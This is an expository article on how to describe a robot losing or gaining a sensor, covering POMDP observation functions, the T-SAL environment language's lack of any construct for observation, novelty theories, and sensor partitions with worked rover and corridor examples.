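# Observability changes in agent environments: describing what happens when a robot loses or gains a sensor

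## States, observations and sensors

An observability change is a change in what a machine can detect of its surroundings, while the surroundings and the rules governing how they evolve stay the same. Suppose a small delivery rover navigates a town by GPS and its receiver fails halfway through a round. The streets, the rover's motors and the parcel's destination are unchanged, but the rover can no longer determine its position. Engineers meet such changes when a component breaks or someone fits a new one. Researchers who test how artificial agents cope with unexpected events have reason to include these changes in their tests, and to do so they need a way to write them down.

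### The vocabulary

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the rover's control program. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the streets, the customers, the parcel, and the rover's own wheels and battery. A state is everything that is true of the environment at one moment, whether or not the agent can detect it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, adds the usual assumption that a state contains enough information to predict what comes next, so knowing the past would not improve the prediction. If the rover's motors lose power after a long climb because they are hot, the state should include motor temperature.

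Listing states one by one is rarely practical, so designers break them up into fluents, which are named properties whose values can change, such as the rover's position, heading or battery charge. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) gives the example of a cart's velocity, a fluent that has a particular value, such as zero, in a given state. A state of the whole environment consists of one value for every fluent. The number of states grows quickly as fluents are added. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot with five possible locations and a mailbox that may or may not contain mail, which makes ten states. Including whether the robot is carrying mail doubles that to twenty.

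An action is something the agent does that can affect the state, such as turning left. An observation is what the agent receives through its sensors at one moment, such as a pair of coordinates, a camera image or a battery gauge reading. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on the observations it has received.

Boutilier and colleagues distinguish two records of the same run. The system trajectory lists the actual states and actions, while the observable history lists only the observations and actions. A policy can use only the observable history, but people judge the agent by the trajectory. A rover that leaves a parcel at the wrong door has failed, even if all its readings were consistent with being at the right one.

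### The rover as a POMDP

The standard formal model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as the tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O).

| Part | What it specifies | For the rover |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every combination of street segment, heading, battery charge and parcel status |
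| A | the possible actions | drive ahead, turn left, turn right, hand over the parcel |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | "drive ahead" usually moves the rover one segment on, but on a wet kerb it may leave the rover where it was |
| R(s, a) | the expected immediate reward for action a in state s | a gain for a handover at the right door, a loss for one at any other door |
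| Ω | the possible observations | every combination of GPS reading (or "no fix"), camera image and gauge reading |
| O(s′, a, o) | the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′ | at a given corner, coordinates close to that corner are likely and distant ones are not |

S, A, T and R alone make up a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state. Ω and O add the sensors. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the long run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

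The observation function O can describe an unreliable sensor as well as one that misses part of the state. The office robot's mail sensor has both faults. In the mailroom, it returns "mail" with probability 0.92 when mail is waiting and 0.05 when the box is empty, and otherwise returns "no mail". Anywhere else in the building it always returns "no mail", so the reading there carries no information about the mail.

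The action appears in O because the agent may have to do something to get a reading. The office robot's "check mail" action produces an observation without changing the state. Kaelbling and colleagues do not formally distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of each. For example, a rover that drives to the next corner to look for a street sign also uses battery charge.

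When the rover's GPS receiver fails, S, A, T and R stay the same, but O changes so that the GPS part of the observation is "no fix" with probability 1 in every state.

### Full, partial and absent observability

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* treats machines that detect everything and machines that detect nothing as special cases of one general observation model. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses a more compact version, in which each state s yields exactly one observation, o(s). If o is the identity function, the observation is the state, and the process is fully observable. If o is constant, every state yields the same observation, and the process is unobservable. Anything in between is partially observable. The rover was in between even with a working receiver, which located it on the map but could not detect whether the customer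 was at home.

How complicated a policy has to be depends on how much the agent can observe. Boutilier and colleagues explain that under full observability, the agent can choose well from the current state alone, or from the state and the time remaining if the task has a deadline. With no observations, a policy is a fixed list of actions, one for each step.

A fixed list of actions can be a good policy if the agent knows the initial state and can predict the effect of every action and outside event exactly, because it would learn nothing from sensors. According to Boutilier and colleagues, classical AI planning implicitly assumed that the agent observes nothing during execution, and often also assumed this perfect knowledge. A planning language built on these assumptions does not need an observation function.

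### Memory and belief

An agent that observes only part of its environment, and cannot predict perfectly what will happen, needs memory. Suppose that two crossings in the town look the same to the rover's camera, but the route goes left at one and right at the other. A policy that depends only on the current image must treat both crossings alike, so a fixed choice will be wrong at one of them. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness helps, because deterministic policies of this kind tend to get trapped in loops, but that effective behaviour requires memory of earlier actions and observations. If the rover remembers passing a church two turns ago, and only one of the crossings is two turns from a church, it can work out which crossing it has reached.

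An agent can summarize its history compactly as a belief, written b, which assigns a probability to each state. Kaelbling and colleagues show that once the agent has computed its belief properly, further details of its past add no information about the current state. A single best guess would not be enough, because it leaves out how uncertain the agent is. A rover that gives its most likely position a probability of 0.99 should drive on, but at 0.3 it might do better to stop and look for a sign.

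After action a and observation o, the new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state s′, based on the old belief and the possible effects of the action. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights each state by how likely the sensors were to return o in that state after action a. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the results add up to 1.

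Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the formula with a row of four cells, with the goal in cell 3. The agent can go east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent with no room to move stays put. Its only sensor distinguishes the goal from everything else, so cells 1, 2 and 4 look alike. At the start, the agent considers those three equally likely. It moves east and does not observe the goal. Prediction alone gives the four cells probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Not observing the goal rules out cell 3, and dividing the other probabilities by their sum gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without observing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent is probably in cell 4, even though its sensor cannot distinguish that cell from cells 1 and 2.

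If the same agent is given a receiver that returns the cell number without error, the formula puts all the probability on one cell after one reading. The cells, the moves and their chances of success are the same in both calculations, and only O differs.

The belief formula also describes the rover's first minutes after its receiver fails. The rover does not get lost at once, because its last belief was good. But suppose each move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the rover in place, as with Boutilier and colleagues' office robot. After ten attempts to advance along a street without recognisable marks, the probability that the rover has advanced the full ten segments is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

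*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls exact beliefs computationally intractable for any reasonably sized problem. Engineers often use a Kalman filter instead, which maintains a best estimate with an ellipse of uncertainty around it. Kaelbling and colleagues object that an ellipse does not suit a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Agents that learn from experience can also construct their own summary of the history during training, but this summary is not guaranteed to preserve everything a belief would.

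### Observability in control theory

In the everyday sense, a variable is observable if the agent's sensors reveal it at the moment in question, but control engineers define observability over a stretch of time. According to a course text from MIT OpenCourseWare, a system is observable exactly when its inputs and outputs determine its initial state uniquely. A topic page from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, credits the concept to Rudolf Kalman in 1960 and says it requires every distinct initial state to produce a distinguishable series of outputs.

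A basic GPS receiver measures only position, but the rover's heading is still observable in the control-theoretic sense because it can be inferred from successive positions. If the rover drives straight ahead and its second position is ten metres north of its first, it was pointing north. *GPS-aided Visual Wheel Odometry* (2023) tested the same kind of inference on recorded data from a vehicle with a camera and wheel sensors. It simulated GPS by adding noise to the true positions, and started the estimator with yaw (heading) errors of up to 170 degrees in either direction. The yaw error converged as the estimator processed the positions.

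The inference is no longer possible once the positions stop arriving. *Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2019), a review of navigation by camera and motion sensors, reports that such a system can recover its velocity and tilt but not its global position or global yaw. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) reaches the same result for systems without an absolute reference for position or heading, and finds that GPS positions make the whole navigation state observable again. So a rover left with a camera and motion sensors has lost its reference for heading as well as position. It can carry its last known values of both forward for a while, but it cannot correct the errors that build up. A magnetometer, which senses direction from the Earth's magnetic field, would correct the heading but leave the position uncertain.

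Whether an observer can infer something it has no sensor for depends on how the environment behaves as well as on the sensors. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a set of small systems in which an error can occur. The observer has the same sensors in each, and none of them detects the error. In one system, a visible signal always appears two steps after the error, so the observer can work out that the error has happened. In another, everything visible continues exactly as before, and the observer never finds out. In a third, the signal always comes eventually, so the observer will learn of the error, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

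An observability change is a change in the observation function, so it concerns observability in the everyday sense. Whether the rover can make up for its lost receiver by inference is a separate question, and the answer may differ between a town full of landmarks and an empty car park.

The difficulty arises earlier, in the description of the environment. A description can specify exactly the states of the world and the rules by which they change, but omit what the agent can detect of them. Such a description cannot express the failure of the rover's receiver, because it is identical before and after the failure. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own environment language, T-SAL, giving the example of a robot that gains or loses awareness of its location through a GPS sensor.

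## What T-SAL describes and what it leaves out

T-SAL, the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language, is a formal language for describing an environment and the changes a tester makes to it. Before it appeared in 2023, experts usually built the surprises for a robustness test by hand, inside one simulator. A change written for a Monopoly simulator had no equivalent in a physics game like Angry Birds, so it was hard to tell whether agents in the two had faced comparable difficulties. Several theories defined novelty in general terms, but relative to an individual agent's past experience. Molineaux and colleagues objected that researchers using such a definition cannot compare two agents on the same novelty unless both have the same history.

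T-SAL describes the environment without referring to what any agent knows. An environment transformation is an edit that turns one description into another. Two laboratories that apply the same edits to the same description should get the same test, even if their agents differ. A program can also pick edits at random, and so produce surprises no expert thought of.

T-SAL descends from PDDL, the planning domain definition language. Since 1998, planning researchers have used PDDL to write the rules of an environment as a "domain" and a starting state with a goal as a "problem". A later relative, PDDL+, added events and processes for changes that no agent chooses, and T-SAL includes both.

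### Domains and scenario generators

Molineaux and colleagues explain T-SAL with cart-pole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Their version adds loose blocks and allows several carts. An environment's rules make up its domain, which has eight parts.

| Part | What it contains | Cart-pole example |
|---|---|---|
| types | kinds of object and kinds of value | CART, BLOCK, SPEED, ANGLE |
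| supertypes | which types derive from which | SPEED derives from REAL, the type for real numbers |
| constants | named objects that exist in every run | a cart that is always there |
| functions | templates for fluents | CART-VELOCITY takes a cart and has a SPEED as its value |
| axioms | rules that derive a true-or-false fluent from other fluents | a cart is UPRIGHT while its pole stays within a small angle |
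| actions | what agents can do, under what conditions and with what effects | PUSH raises the velocity of a cart that the agent controls |
| events | instantaneous changes that no agent chooses | FINISHES gives an agent the win when its cart is upright and almost still |
| processes | continuous changes | the pole's angle changes with its angular motion until someone wins |

A function applied to an object is a fluent. For example, the function CART-VELOCITY applied to CART1 is the fluent for CART1's velocity. Events can happen as soon as their triggers hold, with some probability when their triggers hold, or at random times with a given average frequency.

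The other half of the description is the scenario generator, which determines how each run starts and how the tester scores it. It has six parts: fixed fluent values, default values, generators for objects, generators for values, generators that assign values to fluents, and a performance calculation. In the cart-pole example, an agent's performance is the negative sum of the squared angles of its poles, so the best possible score is zero. The calculation uses the true state rather than the agent's observations.

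Molineaux and colleagues also write a scenario generator for Mudworld, in which rovers cross a six-by-six grid to destinations a few cells away. Each location has a 30 percent chance of being muddy, and mud slows a rover to about half speed. The description includes these facts about the state but not whether a rover can see mud before driving into it, which determines whether it can plan a route around the mud.

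### Editing an environment

Molineaux and colleagues divide the edits into R-transformations, which change the domain, and T-transformations, which change the scenario generator. They took the letters from Geraint Wiggins's theory of creative systems, where R stands for the rules that constrain a universe and T for the rules for moving through it.

There are 30 R-transformations in four groups:

- Ten change the state space by adding or removing types, type parents, constants, functions and axioms.
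- Six change what agents can do by adding or removing actions, their preconditions and their effects.
- Eight change events. Six of these add or remove events, triggers and effects, and the other two set an event's probability or frequency.
- Six add or remove processes, their conditions and the changes they produce.

The text gives the number of T-transformations as five, but the definitions list six: setting a fluent's value, setting a default, adding an object generator, adding a value generator, adding a fluent generator, and replacing the performance calculation. None of them removes a generator, because a new generator replaces any old one with the same name.

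A short sequence of edits can change a task substantially. In one cart-pole example, four lines give each agent a limited budget for pushing.

| Edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| `ADDFUNCTION(PUSH-BUDGET)` | creates a fluent for an agent's remaining budget |
| `ADDPRECONDITION(PUSH, (> (PUSH-BUDGET ?AG) ?FORCE))` | lets agent ?AG push only while its budget exceeds the force of the push |
| `ADDACTIONEFFECT(PUSH, (DECREASE (PUSH-BUDGET ?AG) ?FORCE))` | subtracts the force of each push from the budget |
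| `ADDFLUENTGENERATOR(PUSH-BUDGET, ALLPERMUTATIONS([AGENTS], CONSTANTFUNCTION(100)))` | starts every agent with a budget of 100 |

The first three lines are R-transformations and the fourth is a T-transformation. If every push has a force of 1, the default in the cart-pole example, an agent gets 99 pushes rather than 100, because the budget must be strictly greater than the force. Anyone with the original description can reproduce this test exactly.

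The T-SAL description is the same whether or not the agent can read its remaining budget of pushes, so a reader could not reproduce that detail from the description. The two versions test different abilities, because an agent that can read its budget could save its pushes for when the pole is about to fall, while an agent that can't would find out about the limit when its pushes stopped working.

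### Why no edit can remove a sensor

Molineaux and colleagues, discussing future work, call it "a known failing" that T-SAL does not describe observation. They conclude that its transformations cannot describe changes in observability either, such as their robot's gain or loss of GPS.

None of the eight parts of a T-SAL domain or the six parts of a scenario generator specifies what an agent receives, and the formal grammar has no construct for an observation. An edit takes a domain and a scenario generator and returns another such pair, so the result doesn't specify observations either, and no sequence of edits can describe the rover's receiver breaking.

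T-SAL can describe a sensor as a physical object. One example gives a camera a random starting position in three dimensions. But the language has no way to specify what the camera detects from that position or which agent receives the image.

The edit that comes closest to hiding a fluent is REMOVEFUNCTION, which deletes it. Deleting the rover's position would remove it from the world as well as from the rover's readings. If the score depends on that position, the environment would also become illegal, because a performance calculation may refer only to functions in the domain.

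### Two workarounds

A tester could model a GPS failure in T-SAL by adding a true-or-false fluent called GPS-WORKING and an event that sets it to false at random times, perhaps more often in cold weather. The agent would still receive the same observations as before, because T-SAL doesn't link fluents to observations. The new fluent also wouldn't yet count under Molineaux and colleagues' definitions of novel objects and agents, which include a new function only if it is relevant, meaning it affects a precondition, a trigger, a process condition or the score.

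The tester could also add a fluent called GPS-READING, which matches the rover's position while the receiver works and becomes "no fix" when it fails. Someone would then have to tell the simulator's programmer to give the agent GPS-READING and withhold the rover's true position. That instruction amounts to an observation function, but it is not part of the T-SAL description. Another laboratory could load the same description, give its agent the true position, and report that the agent coped perfectly with losing GPS.

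The other workaround is to forbid actions that need a location. Suppose the rover has an action DRIVE-TO, which takes it to a given address. The tester adds a precondition that GPS-WORKING must be true, so the rover can no longer drive to addresses once its receiver fails. This changes the dynamics for every agent, including a rover that navigates by landmarks and never used GPS. That rover should be unaffected, but the edited rules stop it from driving to addresses too.

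Even for a rover that depends on GPS, the edit misrepresents the failure. A rover with a broken receiver can still drive, and the danger is that it will drive confidently to the wrong street. The edit rules out that mistake by making the rover unable to drive. It also hides no information, so the stationary rover might still know exactly where it is.

T-SAL preconditions can refer to the agent performing the action, so the tester could exempt rovers that navigate by landmarks. But then the description would have to record how each agent navigates, and a new kind of agent would need a new version of the test. Molineaux and colleagues designed T-SAL to avoid this kind of dependence.

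### An observation function that no edit changes

The same group had already defined an environment in a way that could represent the failed receiver. *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* (Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, 2022) defines an environment as the tuple (S, A, O, Ag, Tu, γ, ω). S and A are the states and actions, as in a POMDP, but here O is the set of possible observations. Ag is the set of agents, Tu determines whose turn it is, and γ gives the transition probabilities. The observation function ω(s, o, α) gives the probability that agent α receives observation o on entering state s.

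The agent appears in ω because different agents may have different sensors. A tester can therefore change one rover's receiver without affecting any other rover's observations, including those of the rover that navigates by landmarks. The definition refers to agents but not to their policies or knowledge, so it still describes the environment.

Dannenhauer and colleagues define a transformation as a pair of environments that produce different experiences for a given agent. Either the transition functions differ, or the observation functions sometimes give that agent different observations. By this definition, losing GPS is an environment transformation even if nothing else changes.

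However, Dannenhauer and colleagues' software cannot change ω. It implements 24 kinds of edit, each of which acts on a construct of PDDL+, such as an action's preconditions, the frequency of an event or the parent of a type. They estimate that a single edit to Data Network, a domain from the 2018 International Planning Competition, can produce at least 1,570,323 new environments, but none of these edits removes a sensor.

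Dannenhauer and colleagues also ran their experiment in a fully observable domain, Data Network, so it provides little evidence about how an agent would cope when part of the state disappears from view. They generated 136 changes to the domain, all of which affected its transition model. For each change, a planner made one plan from the modified rules and another from the original rules, and the researchers simulated both under the modified rules. They report that every change affected performance. Some made the problems trivial, many had a small effect, and a few made the problems slightly harder. The researchers also proposed tests of whether an agent can notice a change and whether it can do anything about it, but left those for later.

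An even earlier framework, by Molineaux and Dannenhauer in 2021, used a refined version of the POMDP. Molineaux and colleagues say they moved away from that framework because it compared the original and modified environments in broad terms, without describing a specific path from one to the other. This made its classifications harder to verify, although it also left less room to describe the same change in different ways. T-SAL lists the edits explicitly, but because it adopts the constructs of PDDL, it no longer has an observation function.

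### Darkness without blindness

Molineaux and colleagues also intended T-SAL to define precisely a list of novelty categories from SAIL-ON. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a test environment for physical reasoning, SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. The programme's working group sorted novelties into eight categories: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives the same list, but with "rules" instead of "environments".

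Neither version has a category for sensing. The working group placed darkness under "environments", with wind and changes in global temperature, as something that can affect the whole task space and does not depend on a specific entity. That fits in one respect, since the light level is a fact about the world. In T-SAL, a tester could describe the light level with a fluent, add a process that lowers it in the evening, and include a solar panel that stops charging at night. But the description could not include the fact that a camera captures less in the dark.

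A broken GPS receiver is harder to classify. It belongs to one particular agent, so it does not fit the description of an environment novelty. The categories for objects, agents and actions cover entities other than the agent under test. The closest match is "events", which covers changes in state that no agent causes, such as a component burning out. But this category accounts only for the damage to the receiver. Describing how that damage deprives the agent of position readings would require an observation function, and T-SAL defines event novelties only in terms of triggers, effects, frequencies and the distributions of fluents.

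The omission matters because people used the list to design tests. In SAIL-ON, some teams generated novelties across the levels of the list, and other teams built agents to handle them. *NovPhy* recommends the list as a way to cover a large space of novelties. But a team could produce examples for all eight categories without changing what an agent can detect.

The categories had other problems. Molineaux and colleagues report that different groups generated novelties to different standards, and that a change's category could depend on how a designer chose to describe the environment. Their formal definitions reduce the inconsistency between groups, but they could not add a category that the working group had left out.

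### Where the sensor belongs

The decision to define novelty by the environment may appear to explain the gap. A GPS receiver is bolted to the rover, and the town is the same with or without it. If the receiver is part of the agent, a language for environments doesn't need to describe it, and a lost sensor would seem to fit better in a theory of novelty based on the agent.

The main theory of that kind, however, places the sensors outside the agent. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has access to the world only through a perceptual operator P, which turns the world state w into an observation x = P(w). P includes the sensors and any processing of their data before it reaches the agent, and can vary over time because hardware can change.

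Cart-pole shows the contrast with T-SAL. In the version by Boult and colleagues, the world state includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the force of a push, but P returns only four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A tester would take away the velocity sensor by removing one number from the output of P.

What makes the theory agent-based is its use of experience. A world state w′ counts as a world novelty if

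min D(w, w′) > δ

where the minimum is over every world state w the agent has experienced, D measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, and δ is a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same condition when D compares the states as they appear through P.

Suppose the rover's receiver fails on a street it has driven down many times. There is no world novelty, but there is an observation novelty if the rover has never received "no fix" before. Boult and colleagues call this combination faux novelty. They give a similar example, in which a transmission glitch corrupts the view of a scene the agent has already seen.

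The label depends on the rover's past. A second rover, whose usual route goes through a tunnel, may have received "no fix" every day. When its receiver fails permanently, "no fix" by itself is familiar, so the rover has to detect that it now gets this reading in places where it used to get a position. The theory allows for this inference, but the same broken receiver can count as a novelty for one rover before it does for the other.

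The strength of the environment-based approach is that a tester can specify the observation function before and after the failure, impose the same change on both rovers, and compare their performance. If the rover with tunnel experience does better, the tester learns something about the value of that experience. Under the agent-based definition, the two rovers may not have taken the same test.

The agent-based approach is better for determining whether a change matters to a particular agent, and Molineaux and colleagues accept that it can identify how prepared an agent is. One of the cart-pole agents built by Boult and colleagues chooses its pushes by predicting the pole's angle and, to a small extent, its angular velocity, and gives no weight to the cart's position or velocity. It could lose its position sensor and keep pushing as before, but an agent that tries to stay near the middle of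 the track would struggle without that sensor. A description of the environment alone does not show this difference.

Boult and colleagues also argue that any theory that works by generating novelties must be incomplete, because listing the possible worlds and the transformations between them defines a closed world, and an open world can always contain something else. T-SAL, for example, has 36 kinds of edit and still cannot break a receiver. But even if some changes will always be missing, sensor changes need not be among them, and an explicit list lets people see what is missing and add it. A definition that only recognises novelties also gives testers no way to produce them.

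The agent-based theory is also difficult to apply to sensors because its two measures of regret can differ widely when a sensor fails. Boult and colleagues define regret as how much worse an agent did than it could have done. World regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows the true state, and observation regret can compare it with the best agent that receives the same observations. If the rover leaves a parcel at the wrong door after losing its GPS, world regret is high because an oracle would have found the right door. Observation regret may be close to zero if no agent with the same remaining sensors could have done better. Boult and colleagues call a novelty a nuisance when the two measures differ this much, and say that evaluations should avoid such cases or at least account for them. Avoiding them would exclude many sensor failures, including some of the most realistic ones.

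Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to include sensors without deciding whether they belong to the agent or the environment. He proposes requirements for a theory of environmental change, but not a formal language. The theory should describe space and time, the structures in the world, the processes that change them, and the constraints they obey. The processes he lists include physical ones, the effects of agents' actions, and perceptual processes, which turn information about objects into an agent's perceptions. Perceptual processes depend on features of the world, such as distance, illumination and whether one object blocks another, and on features of the agent, such as its acuity. A transformation can add, remove or alter any of these processes, and one of his examples is creating a blind spot.

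Molineaux and colleagues present T-SAL as an example of the kind of theory Langley asked for. It has counterparts for two of his three kinds of process, the effects of agents (actions) and physical change (events and processes), but none for perception. When Langley matched the nine varieties of novelty on the early SAIL-ON list to parts of his framework, none corresponded to perceptual processes either.

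In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) imagines a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest. A spider's web tangles one of its rotors, a bird of prey attacks it, and an updraft pushes it off course. A fog bank reduces its visibility, and humidity causes intermittent shorts in its camera controller. Langley treats all five as changes that an autonomous agent should handle. A tester could use T-SAL to describe the web, the bird and the updraft. The tester could also describe the fog and humidity as facts about the weather, but not their effect on what the drone can see.

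The gap in T-SAL therefore comes from the choice of language, not from the dispute over novelty. Molineaux and colleagues write that the environment is responsible for what an agent can observe, which agrees with Boult and colleagues, and the 2022 tuple shows that an environment-based definition can include sensors. A repair would need a ninth part of the domain that gives each agent's observations in each state, along with edits to change it. Existing descriptions could remain valid if full observability were the default. Molineaux and colleagues left the repair to future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has since carried it out.

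## What exactly changes when a sensor is lost or gained

In POMDP notation, an observability change replaces the observation function and leaves the states, actions, transitions and rewards alone:

(S, A, T, R, Ω, O) → (S, A, T, R, Ω′, O′), where O′ differs from O

The set of possible observations may also change, because a new sensor can return readings the agent has never received. If the rover took the same actions from the same starting state before and after the change, it would still have the same chance of ending up in each place and earn the same reward there.

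The definition does not cover what the agent knows about the change. A change is announced if someone tells the agent about the new observation function, and silent if the agent has to infer it from its observations. The inference is easy when a failed receiver returns "no fix", but a receiver that keeps repeating the last good position could mislead the rover for several streets.

### Sensors as partitions

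*Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* (LaValle, 2009) describes a noiseless sensor by the states it cannot tell apart. Each reading corresponds to the group of states that produce it. Every state produces exactly one reading, so the groups do not overlap, and together they form a partition of the state space. For example, a sensor that counts how many of four moving bodies are inside a region sorts the states into five groups, one for each count from zero to four. A sensor that also identified the bodies would sort the states into sixteen groups, one for each possible set of bodies in the region.

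The identifying sensor has a finer partition than the counting sensor, meaning that each of its groups lies entirely inside one of the counting sensor's groups. Anyone who knows which bodies are in the region can count them. In LaValle's terms, the finer sensor dominates the coarser one and can simulate it, because some function g turns each fine reading into the corresponding coarse reading.

For noiseless sensors, a sensor loss is therefore a change to a coarser partition, and a sensor gain is a change to a finer one. Removing a component from the observation can never make the partition finer, but it may leave the partition unchanged. If a rover has two perfect thermometers side by side and one breaks, the rover can still tell apart all the states it could before, so the failure is not a sensor loss in this sense.

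Many changes are swaps, in which the robot loses some information and gains other information. Suppose an engineer replaces a car's camera with a radar. The radar can measure the speed of the vehicle ahead from a single reading, which the camera could not do from a single image, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, which the camera could. Neither sensor's partition is finer than the other's. LaValle notes that most pairs of sensors are incomparable in this way.

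A change can also relabel the readings without altering the partition. A compass that switches from degrees to radians distinguishes the same headings. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) calls two sensors equivalent if they induce the same partition, since each can then simulate the other.

The partitions of a state space form a lattice, with full observability at one end and no observability at the other. LaValle (2019) presents this lattice in *Sensor Lattices* as a systematic way to compare how much ambiguity different sensors leave about the state. For any two sensors, the lattice contains their combination, which a designer gets by fitting both. It also contains their finest common coarsening, which has only the information that either sensor could supply alone.

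### A robot in a corridor

A small example adapted from *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) shows how much these changes matter. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 2. A robot starts in one of the other four cells with equal probability. Each step moves it one cell left or right, unless a wall at the end of the corridor blocks it. The run ends when the robot reaches the dock, and the aim is to minimize the average number of steps.

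The robot knows the map and can remember its earlier moves and readings. The table gives the number of steps from each starting cell under the best strategy for each sensor.

| What the robot detects before arrival | From 0 | From 1 | From 3 | From 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| its cell | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| which side of the dock it is on | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| its distance from the dock | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
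| nothing | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |

A robot that detects its cell goes straight to the dock, so it takes an average of (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.5 steps.

A robot that detects only its distance from the dock cannot tell cell 1 from cell 3, or cell 0 from cell 4. Its best strategy is to move right and turn back if the distance does not fall. From cell 1, it reaches the dock in one step, and from cell 0 in two. From cell 3, it moves to cell 4 and the distance rises to 2, so it turns back and takes three steps in all. From cell 4, the wall blocks the first move and the distance stays at 2, so the robot turns back and again takes three steps, counting the blocked move. The average over the four starting cells is (2 + 1 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.25 steps.

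No strategy can improve on this. At either distance, the robot's first move is wrong for one of the two possible cells. A wrong move from distance 1 takes the robot a cell further away and adds two steps, while a wrong move from distance 2 hits the wall and adds one. The shortest routes from the four starting cells total 6 steps, and wrong moves add at least 3, so the best possible total is 9.

A robot that detects nothing until it reaches the dock should go right twice and then left twice. It arrives after two steps from cell 0 and one from cell 1. If it starts in cell 3 or 4, the two moves right leave it in cell 4, and it needs two more to reach the dock. The average is (2 + 1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.75. Turning back after only one move right would save a step from cells 3 and 4, but the robot would then need five steps from cell 0, for an average of 3. By symmetry, going left first gives the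 same averages.

The side sensor and the distance sensor each sort the four starting cells into two groups of two. The sensors are incomparable, since neither grouping refines the other. A robot with the side sensor does as well as one that knows its cell, because the cells the sensor confuses require the same move. The best sensor depends on the task. If the robot had to announce its distance from the dock before moving, the distance sensor would always give the right answer, while a robot with only the side sensor would have to guess and be wrong half the time. Fitting both sensors identifies the cell. Their common coarsening puts all four cells into one group, so it gives the robot no information about its location until it arrives.

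Much of the distance sensor's value depends on the robot having memory. A robot without memory could toss a fair coin at each step to avoid being trapped in a loop. It would then need an expected 4 steps from cell 1 or 3 and 6 from cell 0 or 4. The average is 5 steps, which is more than a robot with memory and no sensor needs.

### Noisy sensors

A noisy sensor can return different readings in the same state. LaValle (2009) gives the example of a position sensor with an error of up to ε in either direction. A reading of 5 could come from any position between 5 − ε and 5 + ε, and a slightly higher reading could come from most of the same positions. The groups of positions that could produce each reading overlap, so they no longer form a partition.

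David Blackwell's ordering, published in 1953, compares noisy sensors by whether one can imitate the other. Suppose an agent takes each reading o and replaces it with a reading o′ drawn at random, with probability L(o, o′). If this procedure reproduces the other sensor exactly, then

O′(s′, a, o′) = Σₒ O(s′, a, o) × L(o, o′)

and O′ is called a garbling of O. The replacement probabilities must not depend on the state, because the agent doing the imitation has only the reading. For noiseless sensors, garbling amounts to the same thing as a coarser partition. A sensor loss in the general sense replaces O with a garbling of it that cannot be reversed, and a gain does the opposite.

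*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) states Blackwell's theorem for finite sets of states and readings: O′ is a garbling of O exactly when O is at least as good as O′ for every single-agent decision problem. So if O′ is not a garbling of O, an agent would do better with O′ on some task.

The office robot described by Boutilier and colleagues has a mail sensor. In the mailroom, it returns "mail" with probability 0.92 when mail is waiting and 0.05 when there is none. If wear reverses one reading in ten at random, these probabilities become 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.836 and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. The worn sensor is a garbling of the original, meaning that its readings are the original readings with random errors added, so it cannot be better for any task.

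Now suppose a technician fits a different model, which returns "mail" with probability 0.99 when mail is waiting and 0.30 when the box is empty. It misses fewer letters but raises more false alarms. A "mail" reading is about 18 times as likely with mail as without on the original sensor, compared with 3.3 times on the new one. A "no mail" reading is about 12 times as likely when the box is empty as when it holds mail on the original, compared with 70 times on the new one. Adding noise to a sensor's readings can't make them more conclusive, so you can't reproduce either sensor by adding noise to the other. The original is better for a robot when wasted trips do much more harm than missed letters, and the new model is better when the reverse is true.

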